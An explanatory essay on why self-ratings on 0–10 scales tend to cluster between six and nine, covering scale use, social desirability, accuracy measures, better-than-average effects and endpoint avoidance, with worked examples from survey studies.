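# Why self-ratings out of ten cluster between six and nine, and what this does to self-assessment studies

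## What happens between knowing yourself and choosing a number?

A self-rating is a number a person picks to describe themselves, such as seven out of ten for cooking, patience or health. Surveys, job appraisals and medical schools collect these numbers partly because they are cheap to gather and partly because no one is better placed to judge some qualities than the person who has them. The answers often cluster between about six and nine, with many people avoiding both ends of the scale.

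The clustering matters most in self-assessment studies, where researchers compare people's self-ratings with a criterion, an outside measure such as a test score or an examiner's mark. When the two disagree, researchers usually conclude that people know themselves poorly, but the disagreement can arise at any of the several steps between knowing something about yourself and choosing a number.

Take the question "How good are you at mental arithmetic, from 0 to 10?" Suppose that someone could solve four in ten of a large standard pool of sums. Their true level is 4, whether or not anyone ever tests them. Privately they think they would get about half right, so their belief is 5. They answer 7. Self-knowledge, in what follows, is how closely private beliefs track true levels. Scale use is the rule by which a person turns a belief into a number. (Arithmetic makes the true level easy to define.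 For kindness there is no pool of sums, and a "true 4" is more of a convenience.)

### From question to answer

The usual account of how people answer survey questions has four steps. *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) describes them for attitudes, with abortion as a main example, but they apply to self-ratings with little change.

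The respondent first interprets the question. "Mental arithmetic" could mean splitting a restaurant bill or multiplying three-digit numbers, so a self-rating can differ from the criterion because the respondent has a different skill in mind. *Measuring Self-assessment* (Ward, Gruppen and Regehr, 2002) cites studies of medical students in which supervisors emphasized cognitive achievement and students emphasized other abilities. The two groups could therefore disagree even if each was right about what it was rating.

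Next, the respondent searches their memory. Tourangeau and Rasinski describe this as a kind of sampling, because nobody retrieves everything relevant and the most accessible memories are overrepresented. One embarrassing mistake at a shop counter yesterday may outweigh ten years of correct sums. The respondent then forms a judgement by weighing these memories against some standard. Finally, they match the judgement to one of the available options, and may also edit their answer to keep it consistent with earlier ones or make it more acceptable.

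Because the search is a sample, the same person can give different answers on different days without having changed. Tourangeau and Rasinski add that survey respondents often have little time or interest, so they take the steps superficially. Thirty years later, Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, still found the account useful but wanted to add theories of motive and social setting. One of these concerns satisficing, which means giving an acceptable answer with little thought instead of the most accurate one. A satisficer may say "seven" after almost no search, in which case they have hardly formed a belief about themselves.

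### A formula for the reported number

A simple formula keeps the later steps apart:

*report = shift + slope × belief + image motive + noise*

The respondent rounds the result to a whole number. Anything below 0 becomes 0, and anything above 10 becomes 10.

Much of the work on this question comes from economics. *Limited Self-knowledge and Survey Response Behavior* (Falk, Henkel and colleagues, 2025) models a respondent who has a true level of some trait, receives only a noisy signal of it, and reports a best guess. If respondents are unsure of themselves, their best guesses lie closer to the population average than their signals do, so the range of beliefs can narrow somewhat before anyone picks a number. The paper extends the model to include scale use, social desirability and simple mistakes.

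The shift and the slope together describe how a person uses a scale. The shift raises or lowers all of a person's answers by the same amount. The slope is how many points the answer rises when the belief rises by one. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, call these numbers a "shifter" and a "stretcher" and give evidence that two are enough. They asked about 3,350 online workers to use a slider from 0 to 100 to rate things that should have the same true answer for everybody, such as the darkness of a circle. Allowing for response errors, each person's answers were close to a straight-line transformation of everyone else's. Over about seven weeks, roughly half of the variation between people in the shifter persisted, as did nearly 90% of the variation in the stretcher. The straight line remains an assumption wherever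 nobody has checked it, and Kaiser (2026), commenting on the paper, lists it first among the method's assumptions. An eleven-point scale is also coarser than the slider used in the study.

Suppose the arithmetic answerer has a shift of 4 and a slope of 0.5. A belief of 5 then becomes a rating of 4 + 2.5, or 6.5, which is halfway from 5 to 8. Falk and colleagues also describe scale use as a pull towards a fixed point on the scale, and they suggest the centre as one possibility. Data from Benjamin and colleagues suggest it may be higher. On questions where the whole sample averaged about 70 out of 100, many demographic groups also averaged about 70, but on questions averaging about 55, many of the groups' averages were further apart. We would expect this pattern if people's lines differ in steepness and cross at around 70.

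The image motive leads people to edit their answers to win approval. Falk and colleagues treat the edited answer as a compromise between the honest answer and the most approved one. If the honest answer is 6.5, the most approved answer is 10, and the approved answer has a weight of 0.2, the image motive adds a fifth of the distance between them, which is 0.7, and raises the rating to 7.2. Where modesty earns approval, the motive can lower the rating instead.

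The rest is noise, such as letting go of a slider too early, misreading a label, or happening to recall a particular memory. If the noise is −0.3, the total is 6.9, and the respondent answers 7.

So the answer is three points too high. Only one of those points comes from a failure of self-knowledge, namely mistaken belief. Scale use adds 1.5 points and the image motive adds 0.7, while noise subtracts 0.3 and rounding adds 0.1.

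Falk and colleagues point out that a pull towards an approved answer has the same algebraic form as a pull towards a favourite part of the scale. Someone with a shift of 5.2, a slope of 0.4 and no image motive would give the same answers as our respondent at every level of belief. But a person's way of using the scale should stay the same from question to question, whereas the approved answer depends on the question.

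### Compression, upward shift and the ends of the scale

Response compression means that reported numbers differ less between people than their true levels do on the same scale. A slope below one produces it. With a shift of 4 and a slope of 0.5, and leaving image and noise aside, people whose beliefs range from 4 to 10 give answers from 6 to 9. Before rounding, the answers keep the same order as the beliefs, and only the distances between them shrink. Rounding then loses information, because seven whole-number beliefs become four answers, with 5 and 6 both reported as 7.

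An upward shift means that reported numbers are higher on average than true levels. It does not necessarily narrow the answers, because if everyone in a group adds two points, the differences between their answers stay the same. It is also distinct from the shift in the formula. The respondent above has a shift of 4, yet would report a belief of 8 as 8 and a belief of 10 as 9. Whether a group that uses the scale this way overrates itself depends on its members' true levels. If they know themselves perfectly, they will overrate themselves by an average of 1.5 points when their true levels average 5, and underrate themselves by an average of half a point when those levels average 9.

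The limits of the scale also squeeze answers together, but only at the ends. If everyone added three points to an accurate belief, people at 7, 8 and 9 would all report 10, and answers would pile up at the top. A cluster from six to nine with few tens looks more like a shallow slope than like uniform inflation cut off at ten, although reluctance to choose the top number could also produce it.

### Flattery that the rater believes

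Social desirability bias is the distortion of answers towards what people approve of. In *Responding to Socially Desirable and Undesirable Topics*, Andersen and Mayerl (2019) define two kinds. Impression management is deliberate misreporting to win approval or escape disapproval, and self-deception, also called self-deceptive enhancement, is a self-report that is inflated but sincere. In the formula, impression management is the image motive, while self-deception is part of the belief. A person at level 4 who sincerely believes they are a 7, and says so, has an image motive of zero.

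The psychologist Delroy Paulhus found early support for the distinction in *Two-component models of socially desirable responding* (1984). He analysed questionnaires used to detect flattering answers and found that they fell into two groups, which he interpreted as self-deception and impression management. When respondents answered publicly rather than anonymously, scores rose most on the questionnaires most closely tied to impression management, which fits the idea that this part of the distortion is for an audience. The Paulhus Lab's *Socially Desirable Responding* page describes a later version that divides each kind by content, separating claims about competence and status from claims about being a good person.

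Response times give less direct evidence. Andersen and Mayerl timed trainee teachers in Germany as they rated their own suitability for the profession. Flattering answers tended to come quickly for desirable traits and slowly for undesirable ones. Andersen and Mayerl take this as a sign of both automatic and deliberate distortion. I think it is weaker evidence about sincerity, because a quick answer may be well practised but insincere.

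### Three scores for accuracy

Researchers have at least three ways to score how closely self-ratings match a criterion, and a group can do well on one and badly on another.

The average error is the mean of self-rating minus criterion, and it is positive when people overrate themselves. The slope against the criterion is how many points self-ratings rise, on average, for each extra point on the criterion. It equals the covariance of self-ratings and criterion divided by the variance of the criterion. This slope differs from the one in the formula above, which relates belief to report, and it falls below one if either scale use or self-knowledge is faulty. The correlation is the same covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. It measures how closely the data points fit a straight line, whatever the line's slope or height.

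Here are three invented groups of four people, whose criterion scores are 2, 4, 6 and 8.

| Group | Self-ratings, in the same order | Average error | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed | 5, 6, 7, 8 | +1.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Scattered | 4, 2, 4, 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Shuffled | 6, 2, 8, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The compressed group has a perfect correlation and could have flawless self-knowledge, but its average error is the worst of the three. Everyone in the scattered group is off by two points, yet the group's average error and slope are both ideal. The shuffled group's average error is also zero, even though its ratings carry no information about who is better than whom. Ward and colleagues warn of this last case, in which every member of a group can be wildly wrong while the two means agree.

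Their review covered 67 studies from higher education and the health professions. Correlation was the most common measure, used in 41 studies, while 27 compared means. A later commentary, *Beyond the Correlation Coefficient in Studies of Self-Assessment Accuracy* (2014), recommends measuring bias as well, since different psychological processes may affect correlation and bias.

If everyone compresses their ratings in the same way, the correlation is unaffected except by rounding. It can mislead when people compress differently. Ward and colleagues construct a case with four students whom an expert rates 7, 5, 3 and 1 on a seven-point scale. All four give themselves a 5. Ward and colleagues count the correlation with the expert as zero, though strictly it is undefined because the self-ratings do not vary, and the students appear to know nothing about their standing. But each student has also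 rated the other three, and all of them put the group in exactly the expert's order. The best student gave the others 4, 3 and 2, so her 5 was the highest rating she gave. The weakest gave the others 6.5, 6 and 5.5, so his 5 was the lowest he gave. The report formula fits the case exactly, with a slope of 0.5 and a shift of 1.5 for the best student, and a slope of 0.25 and a shift of 4.75 for the weakest. The example is invented and extreme, but it proves that a correlation of zero is compatible with perfect knowledge of one's rank.

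A minority of poor self-raters can also make a correlation low. In another of Ward and colleagues' constructed examples, 100 of 120 people rate themselves perfectly, 20 are badly wrong, and the correlation for the whole group is 0.236. The expert ratings that self-ratings are compared with are also an imperfect measure of true ability. They cite a study of trainee orthopaedic surgeons in which the reliability between expert raters averaged only 0.27, so the trainees' self-ratings could hardly have agreed closely with the experts' ratings.

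A researcher who has only the number cannot tell why someone chose it. The arithmetic answerer, whose true level was 4, reached 7 through a mixture of small distortions. Someone else at level 4 sincerely believes they are a 7. Another knows they are a 4 but says 7 to impress the interviewer. A further person knows it too and isn't trying to impress anyone, but uses 7 to mean "not very good". Asking them all again next month would not separate them, because in the model of Falk and colleagues, the steadiest answers come both from people who know themselves perfectly and from people who do not know themselves at all. Telling them apart takes further information, such as the peer ratings for the four students.

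## Do self-ratings really cluster between six and nine?

If people spread their answers evenly across a 0–10 scale, about 36% would fall from six to nine, because those are four of the eleven options. Answers cluster there if the actual share is well above that. Many studies report only the average, which can't show a cluster. If half of a group answers 4 and half answers 10, the average is 7 even though nobody chose a number from six to nine.

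### How many people choose each number

In July 1988 interviewers showed 1,032 German adults a picture of a ladder and asked how successful they had been in life so far. For 480 of them, the rungs ran from 0, "not at all successful", to 10, "extremely successful". The other 552, chosen at random, saw the same end labels, but rungs numbered from −5 to +5. *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991) gives the share of people who chose each rung.

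*We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers* (Koppel, Andersson and colleagues, 2023) gives similar detail for American drivers recruited online. The drivers estimated how they ranked among all drivers in their state, once for safety and once for skill. For each question, about 400 of them chose from eleven options: five bands below the middle, one marked "50% (average)", and five bands above it.

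The table numbers the options in both studies from 0 for the lowest to 10 for the highest, and gives the percentage of people who chose each.

| Option | Success, rungs 0 to 10 | Success, rungs −5 to +5 | Driving safety | Driving skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 20 | 9 | 6.0 | 14.6 |
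| 6 | 14 | 9 | 8.2 | 10.0 |
| 7 | 20 | 23 | 13.2 | 16.2 |
| 8 | 20 | 35 | 26.6 | 25.5 |
| 9 | 6 | 14 | 29.5 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 13.2 | 8.1 |
| 6 to 9 together | 60 | 81 | 77.5 | 70.1 |

So every column has a cluster. It is loosest for success on the 0–10 ladder, the only plain mark out of ten in the table, where people chose 5 as often as 7 or 8, and 6 less often than any of those.

If the drivers who volunteered were typical of their states, accurate answers would put about a tenth of them in each band above the middle. Options 6 to 9 would then hold about 40% of them, rather than the 70% or more who chose those options.

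Less complete figures suggest a cluster for some other abilities. Rust Blog's *Rust Survey 2019 Results* (2020) reported a clear peak around 7 when users of Rust, a programming language, rated their expertise in it. In a survey by LendingTree, an American loan-comparison company, 74% of drivers rated their own driving at least 7 on a scale from 1 to 10. *Correlates of Self-Estimated Intelligence* asked 517 adults to estimate their intelligence from 0 to 100. The men averaged 74 and the women 72. The men's standard deviation was 13, so if their answers followed a bell curve, about two thirds of them fell between 61 and 88.

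### Where the cluster is missing

The same 517 people rated their looks lower than their intelligence, and those ratings were more spread out. Men averaged 61 and women 56. The group also rated how religious they were on a scale from 1 to 9 and averaged only 2.1, so people evidently will use the bottom of a scale when they don't mind a low rating.

People's ratings of their own looks are the clearest counter-example. In 2017 YouGov asked people in Britain to rate their own attractiveness from 0 to 10, with 5 marked as "average". Forty per cent chose 5, 19% chose something lower, about 32% chose 6 to 9, and 2% chose 10. The share choosing 6 to 9 is slightly smaller than an even spread would give, even after excluding the 7% who gave no number. Among people aged 18 to 24, 37% chose 6 or 7, compared with 18% of those aged 55 and over.

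The word "average" beside the 5 may explain why 40% of Britons called their looks average. Data from Koppel and colleagues partly test this, because some of their drivers chose from ten bands with no middle option. For skill, 91% of drivers placed themselves in the upper half without a middle option, compared with 78% when there was one. For safety, the figures were 93% and 91%. So a label in the middle can draw people to it, but it drew a far smaller share of drivers than of Britons rating their looks. The trait being rated seems to matter too, although the two surveys also differ in country and in how the question was posed.

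Americans rated their looks similarly when given descriptions instead of numbers. In a 1999 Gallup telephone poll of 1,021 adults, 54% chose "average", 42% chose something better, and little more than 2% chose something worse. The British respondents were much more willing to rate themselves below average, perhaps because it is easier to pick a 4 than to tell an interviewer that you are "somewhat below average in attractiveness". The surveys were also done eighteen years apart and in different countries, so there may be other reasons.

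Students can also be modest about a skill. In *Exploring Higher Education Competencies through Spreadsheet Self-Assessment & Time* (2024), Csernoch, Kiss and colleagues asked 173 students at a Hungarian university to rate their spreadsheet knowledge from 0 to 100 before taking a test. The average rating was 47, with a standard deviation of 21. Some said they had no experience with spreadsheets, despite years of computing lessons at school.

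Even these ratings may have been too high, since the students later scored about 35% both on paper and in Excel. But a score of 35% on one test doesn't necessarily mean 35 out of 100 in spreadsheet knowledge, and a harder test would have made the same students look more overconfident.

### What the low numbers mean

The German ladder experiment shows that the numbers printed on a scale can change how people rate themselves. On the 0–10 ladder, 34% of people chose one of the lower rungs, from 0 to 5. On the ladder that started at −5, only 13% chose the matching rungs, from −5 to 0. With both ladders scored from 0 to 10, the averages were 6.4 and 7.3 respectively. People were assigned to a ladder at random, so the two groups should have been about equally successful and should have thought about equally well of themselves. The 0.9-point difference therefore comes from the numbers on the card.

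The −5 to +5 ladder also produced the tighter cluster, with 81% of people on the four rungs that match 6 to 9, against 60%. (The standard deviations printed in the paper, 1.03 and 0.56, cannot be right for these distributions. The percentages imply about 1.8 and 1.6.)

Schwarz and colleagues think that people use the numbers to work out what the words mean. "Not at all successful" could describe a life without notable successes or a life of failures. A 0 beside it suggests the first meaning, and a −5 suggests the second. Someone whose life has gone all right, with no triumphs or disasters, might choose 4 on the 0–10 ladder because they have had only a little success. The same rung on the −5 to +5 ladder is −1, which sounds like a mild failure, so they might choose 0 or +1 instead.

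A simpler explanation is that people don't like to give themselves a negative score. To test this, the researchers gave an anonymous questionnaire to 101 German students, half of whom rated their parents instead of themselves. When the scale ran from −5 to +5 instead of 0 to 10, the students' average rating of their own success rose from 6.0 to 7.4, and of their parents' success from 7.0 to 8.1. Ratings of childhood happiness also rose for both students and parents. The researchers argue that vanity should have affected the self-ratings more than the ratings of parents. But people may want their parents to look good too, which weakens the argument.

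Their last experiment avoids this problem by asking about strangers. Twenty-two students read a stranger's rating of his satisfaction with his health and guessed how often he had seen a doctor in the past month. They guessed 1.0 visits on average if his rating was 1 on a 0–10 scale, and 2.2 if it was the equivalent −4 on a −5 to +5 scale. They also guessed that a student had failed about twice as many exams when he rated his exam success at −3 rather than at the equivalent 2. The sample is tiny, but the students had no reason to flatter or protect these strangers, and they still took the negative numbers to mean something worse.

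Changing a scale's numbering therefore changes the shift, and perhaps the slope, in the formula for a reported number, but not the belief. This effect also suggests an innocent reason why so few people use the bottom of an ordinary 0–10 scale to rate a skill. If 0 means that the skill is absent, a 2 for driving would describe someone who can barely drive, and few people with a licence are that bad.

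### Does seven mean "good" or "good enough"?

In *Reassessing Qualitative Self-Assessments and Experimental Validation*, Chapman, Ortoleva and colleagues (2025) ask readers to imagine an optometrist asking them to rate their eyesight from 0 to 10. It is hard to say what each number would mean, or whether members of the same family would use the numbers the same way.

In the LendingTree survey, 74% of drivers rated themselves 7 or higher, but only 54% described themselves as above average compared with others on the road. So at least 20% of all drivers gave themselves a 7 or better without claiming to be above average. They make up more than a quarter of the high raters, and for them a 7 or an 8 can't have meant much more than ordinary competence. Treating 5 as the average, and every 7 as a claim to be above it, will therefore overstate how highly these drivers think of themselves.

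School marks might explain this. A person who grew up with tests on which 70% was a modest pass might read 7 out of ten the same way. But none of these surveys included questions about schooling or comparisons between countries with different marking systems, so the idea remains a guess. The German ladder is slight evidence against it as a full explanation, because 7 and 8 were popular there even though German schools traditionally mark from 1 for the best work to 6 for the worst. A proper test would give the same question, with the same labels, to people who grew up with different kinds of marks.

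Sevens and eights are also popular when people rate other things. In *Beautiful secrets* (2022), a study of passwords made from pictures, 44 people gave 3,722 ratings to attractive images on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 6.1, but the most common ratings were 7 and 8. When YouGov asked people how good-looking their ideal partner would be, 5, 7 and 8 each drew 23% of the answers, while 10 drew only 12%. So self-flattery can't fully explain the preference for seven and eight. However, 31 of the 44 picture raters used the whole scale at some point.

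### Better than average, except at hard things

The better-than-average effect is the tendency of most people to place themselves above the average person. It is a separate finding from the cluster, because people can claim to be above average without using numbers and, as the LendingTree drivers show, a person who chooses 7 isn't necessarily making that claim. But if people think of 5 as average, the effect will push their answers towards the upper half of the scale.

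*The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 291 samples totalling more than 950,000 people. The effect size was 0.78, meaning that the average gap between people's ratings of themselves and of an average peer was 0.78 times the standard deviation of those gaps. If the gaps follow a bell curve, nearly four in five people rate themselves above an average peer. The researchers found little sign that journals had inflated the figure by favouring positive results.

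Some of this may not be error. If nine drivers have had no accidents and a tenth has had ten, the average is one accident, and nine of the ten are better than average. But no more than half of a group can be above the median, so Zell and colleagues regard percentile questions, like those the American drivers answered, as the least ambiguous evidence of bias.

Some groups that rate themselves above average are above average. In *Gender Differences in Self-Estimated Intelligence*, university participants estimated their own IQ at 108 on average. That looks inflated compared with the general population's average of 100, but the participants' measured average was 111.

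People also disagree about what they are rating. The Association for Psychological Science's *When It Comes To Driving* describes four experiments by Michael Roy and Michael Liersch, who found that people use their own definitions of good driving. A cautious driver and a fast one can each be better than average by their own standards. Participants seemed to know their standards were personal, because they often expected others to rate them about 10% lower than they rated themselves.

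The effect is larger for personality traits than for abilities, and it varies widely within each. In May 2025 YouGov asked 2,293 Americans to compare themselves with the average person in 60 areas. More than half claimed to be above average in only 17 of them. Forty-one per cent called themselves far above average in trustworthiness, while 33% called themselves far below average at running and 29% at singing. The share claiming to be above average at driving, 57% of men and 42% of women, was lower than in the percentile studies. For intelligence, the share was 63% of men and 49% of women, or about 56% overall. It was higher in *65% of Americans believe they are above average in intelligence*, where people only had to agree or disagree that they were more intelligent than the average person. There, 65% agreed and 23% disagreed.

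The effect reverses on hard tasks. People generally place themselves below the median at juggling and riding a unicycle. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy attribute this to imperfect information rather than vanity or modesty. People know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they rely on their prior expectations, especially when judging others.

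Suppose a student expects a score of about 5 out of 10 and the quiz is easy. She thinks she got 9, allows for a few lucky guesses, and settles on 8.5. She knows less about how the other students did, so she raises her guess for them only to 7.5 and concludes that she beat them. After a very hard quiz, she might put herself at 1.5 and the others at 3, and conclude that she did worse than they did.

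Moore and Healy tested this on 82 students, each of whom took eighteen ten-question quizzes and earned money for good scores and accurate predictions. After each quiz, but before seeing the answers, the students estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. On easy quizzes they overestimated their score relative to the other person's by 0.48 questions. On hard quizzes they underestimated it by 1.36 questions, and on medium ones they were almost exactly right.

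The students' estimates of their own scores are just as useful here, since they are also numbers out of ten. After the hard quizzes, the students estimated that they had scored 1.5, and their actual average was 0.7. They estimated 5.9 after the medium quizzes and 8.6 after the easy ones. When each point stands for one correct answer, people do not keep to the range from six to nine.

The theory also fits YouGov's list fairly well. Running a long way or singing in tune is hard, while honesty is common and hard to observe in others. But trustworthiness could also come top because people care more about being honest than about singing well. Moore and Healy acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain why both the effect and its reversal tend to be stronger when people compare themselves with others directly than when they rate themselves and others separately.

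### Who gives these answers?

General-population surveys often show a different pattern. Chapman and colleagues examined self-ratings of traits such as trust, generosity and willingness to take risks on scales from 0 to 10, and counted how often people chose 0, 5 or 10. In a worldwide survey, 40% of the answers about trust were one of those three numbers, so at most 60% can have fallen between 6 and 9. In representative American samples the figure was 30%, close to the 27% that an even spread would give. People in the lowest third on a reasoning test chose the three numbers more often than others, and students chose them less often than the general public. Studies that use only students may therefore show a clearer cluster than studies of the public.

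On this evidence, self-ratings often cluster between six and nine when people rate something they value and mostly have, such as intelligence or the ability to drive. Ratings of success in life also cluster there, more strongly when the low numbers suggest failure. The cluster largely disappears for looks when 5 is marked as average, and for skills the raters find difficult or have hardly practised. Nearly all of these figures come from Europe and the United States. The better-than-average effect is smaller among East Asians than among European Americans, so the same questions might well produce lower ratings in Japan or China.

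## Do people avoid the ends of any scale?

Hardly any of the Germans on the 0–10 ladder rated their success in life at 10, and hardly any Britons rated their looks that highly. Endpoint avoidance, a reluctance to choose the lowest or highest number on a scale, would explain this. But perhaps people don't know how successful they are, or don't want to boast, or very few of them are anywhere near a 10. Asking people to rate their height helps isolate the reluctance, because most people know roughly how tall they are and have little reason to lie about it.

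### Rating your own height

Oswald (2008), in *On the Curvature of the Reporting Function*, asked 219 students at Warwick University how tall they felt relative to their gender. The students put a cross on a line from "very short" to "very tall", and Oswald converted its position to a number from 0 to 10. The researchers then measured the students' height.

If people avoided the ends of the scale, their ratings would rise steadily through the middle heights and level off among the very short and the very tall. Oswald found hardly any levelling off. When he analysed men and women separately, he could not rule out a straight line, and the correlation between rated and measured height was 0.85 for women and 0.81 for men. But he had only about a hundred people of each sex, so he could have missed slight levelling off.

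Oswald's fitted lines also show why so few people would mark the ends of this scale. The women's line reaches 0 at 146 cm and 10 at 184 cm, and the men's reaches 0 at 148 cm and 10 at 200 cm. Very few adults are that short or that tall.

People can inflate even their height ratings. The average woman rated her height at 4.9, about where an average woman should be, but the average man rated his at 6.0. Being tall is arguably more of an asset to men, and they rated themselves generously even though they could probably see that someone was about to measure them.

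In a pilot survey reported in *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, Samuelsson, Dupret and colleagues asked 128 people in Britain what height they would count as a 0, a 5 and a 10. The average answers were 138, 169 and 197 cm. Someone who spaced the numbers evenly between those points would rate a height of 155 cm at 2.7 and one of 190 cm at 8.8. So a man of 190 cm who knows his height and is willing to choose a 10 would still answer 9.

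The scale for income was more lopsided. On average, people put 0 at about £12,000, 5 at £33,000 and 10 at £177,000, though a few very high answers inflated the last figure. An income of £60,000 rates only a 6 on that scale.

The same people rated their satisfaction with life, and none of them chose 10. When asked what a 10 meant, 34% said it was the most satisfied any human could be, and 42% said it was the most satisfied they personally could become. If they had those meanings in mind when they gave their ratings, a 10 would have been a remarkable claim. But Samuelsson and colleagues suspect that some people hadn't thought about the ends of the scale until they were asked. In addition, 30% defined the top and bottom in different terms.

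### How uneven are the steps?

In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) repeated Oswald's method in two larger surveys, of 976 and 1,147 people, who reported their height instead of having it measured. They calculated the average height of the people who chose each number, then the gaps between neighbouring averages. If people avoid the ends of the scale, the outermost gaps should be wide, because moving someone from 9 to 10 would take a lot of extra height.

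Kaiser and Lepinteur summarised the gaps in an index that is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap accounts for the whole difference. The index was 0.14 for height in both surveys, and 0.24 and 0.17 for weight. They call scale use "only mildly non-linear". However, the index by design doesn't show where on the scale the uneven gaps are. On a 0–10 scale, it would be 0.14 if the two outermost gaps were each 2.3 times as wide as each of the eight between them, but uneven gaps in the middle could give the same value. A value of 0.14 therefore rules out an extreme reluctance to use the ends, but not a moderate one.

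They also had people arrange the numbers of a life satisfaction scale along a line to show how far apart they thought the numbers were. About 36% of those who passed the attention and comprehension checks said they meant the steps to be equal, and very few produced a strongly uneven scale. *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales* (Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) is less reassuring. It uses long interviews to examine how people arrive at their answers, and argues against simply assuming that the steps are equal.

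*What's the Measure?* (Hilbert, Pargent and colleagues, 2022) reports the least encouraging results. Participants stated their age, height and weight, then rated themselves on each using a five-point scale, from a personal point of view, a general one and an outsider's. The ratings were a poor guide both to the averages and to the differences between people. The outsider's view reflected the differences best, perhaps because imagining how others see you encourages a more widely shared standard. In a second study, the researchers replaced the positively worded statements with neutral ones and tried both four and five options, which helped only slightly.

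Hilbert and colleagues show that people can know a quantity exactly and still give a rating that carries little information about it. But this could happen because people compare themselves with different groups, even if none of them avoid the ends of the scale.

Averaging over several raters removes much of this distortion. Dawes, in *Suppose We Measured Height With Rating Scales Instead of Rulers*, had 25 men in a university psychology department rate one another's height on five different scales. The average of the five ratings each man received correlated with his stated height at 0.88 to 0.94, depending on the scale. Even a correlation this high doesn't rule out that everyone avoided the ends of the scales.

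### Judgements that drift towards the middle

Answers can also bunch together because of contraction bias, in which judgements shift towards the middle of a range. If someone estimates the lengths of lines between 10 and 50 cm, and each estimate shifts a fifth of the way towards 30 cm, they will judge the shortest line to be 14 cm and the longest 46 cm. Contraction bias differs from endpoint avoidance because it alters the judgement itself, so it can happen even when people answer in centimetres and have no end of a scale to avoid.

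Self-reported heights show a similar pattern. *Self-reported versus measured height, weight and body mass index* (1995), a study of British teenagers, found that tall, thin people were more likely to understate their height, and shorter, fatter people to overstate it. This complicates Kaiser and Lepinteur's result, because if very tall people understate their height, the height gap between those who choose 9 and those who choose 10 will look narrower than it is. That could hide some endpoint avoidance.

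The psychologist Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory describes how the other things a person has in mind affect a rating. It combines two positions: how far something lies between the lowest and highest examples, and what share of the other examples it beats. With equal weights, which are a common approximation, the formula for a 0–10 scale is:

*rating = 10 × (½ × position in the range + ½ × share of others beaten)*

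Suppose a man is 180 cm tall and his four colleagues are 160, 165, 170 and 200 cm. He is halfway between the shortest and the tallest, so his position in the range is 0.5. He is taller than three of the four, so his share is 0.75. His rating is the average of these two numbers multiplied by 10, or about 6. If his colleagues were 160, 190, 195 and 200 cm tall, he would still be halfway along the range but taller than only one of them, and his rating would fall to about 4.

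In both groups the shortest man gets a 0 and the tallest gets a 10, so the theory doesn't by itself predict that people avoid the ends. It can predict this if people also think of cases more extreme than anyone present. If raters also imagine a man of 140 cm and another of 220 cm in the first group, the real men's ratings run only from 2.1 to 7.9. Someone rating their own driving may likewise be thinking of racing champions and of people who have never driven. Nobody knows exactly which examples people call to mind, so it is hard to use the theory to predict a particular self-rating.

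### Habits that follow people between questions

Some people may avoid the ends out of habit. A response style is a person's habit of using certain parts of a scale whatever the question. People with an extreme style favour the lowest and highest numbers, those with a midpoint style favour the middle, and those with a non-extreme style avoid both ends.

The simplest way to score a response style is to count answers. If someone answers 0 or 10 to six of 20 questions, their extreme score is 30%, and their non-extreme score can be the remaining 70%. If they answer 5 to another four, their midpoint score is 20%. The questions should cover unrelated topics, because someone who answers 10 to every question about happiness may be happy rather than prone to extreme answers. The scores also need a benchmark, and picking numbers at random on an eleven-point scale would avoid the ends 82% of the time.

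Researchers can also use a statistical model that groups people by the trait levels at which they tend to move from one number to the next. In a group that favors the ends of the scale, each end number covers a wide range of the trait, and the numbers between them cover narrow ranges or are almost unused.

Kutscher and Eid (2024), in *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales*, cite studies in which people's styles of using a scale carried over between topics and lasted for several years. Benjamin and colleagues similarly found that differences in how people stretch a scale largely persisted over seven weeks.

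It is much less clear who has which style. In *The Effect of Rating Scale Length*, Kutscher and Eid (2020) reviewed the evidence on extreme responding and found contradictory results for age, sex, education and most personality traits. One of the stronger results came from a study in which dislike of ambiguity and a liking for simple answers accounted for nearly a quarter of the variation in extreme responding.

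In an experiment that Kutscher and Eid describe, a tendency to choose the midpoint appeared on scales of nine to eleven points but not on scales of five to seven. In the University at Buffalo's *Strongly agree* (2019), the psychologist Leonard Simms says people may choose the middle because they are unsure, indifferent or lazy. He tested different numbers of options on more than 1,300 people and doubts that having more than six helps much.

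### When people choose their own scale

Kutscher and Eid's 2024 paper reports an experiment with 7,042 employed Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants rated their agreement with eight statements about their lives, such as "People respect me", on a randomly assigned scale of four, six or eleven points. After some other questionnaires, they picked which of the three scales they thought suited the statements best and used it to rate them again.

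The researchers excluded careless respondents, then fitted a model that sorted the rest by how they used the numbers. "Ordinary" users came closest to using the whole scale as intended, but even they neglected some numbers on the longer scales. "Narrow" users relied on one or a few numbers, usually near the top. The table gives the percentage of people in each group.

| Scale | Ordinary | Extreme | Narrow | Fourth group |
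|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned, 4 points | 46 | 19 | 35 | none |
| Assigned, 6 points | 42 | 17 | 18 | 23 (broader version of narrow) |
| Assigned, 11 points | 40 | 14 | 11 | 34 (milder version of extreme) |
| Chosen, 4 points | 58 | 30 | 13 | none |
| Chosen, 6 points | 58 | 23 | 19 | none |
| Chosen, 11 points | 55 | 25 | 20 | none |

On the assigned eleven-point scale, 48% of people leaned towards the ends to some degree, while only 11% kept mostly to 8 or 9. This is hard to reconcile with a general reluctance to use the ends. For every statement, at least 12% of people chose 10. The statements were flattering, which may have helped people overcome any reluctance to use the top of the scale, but those who chose 10 could have chosen 9 instead.

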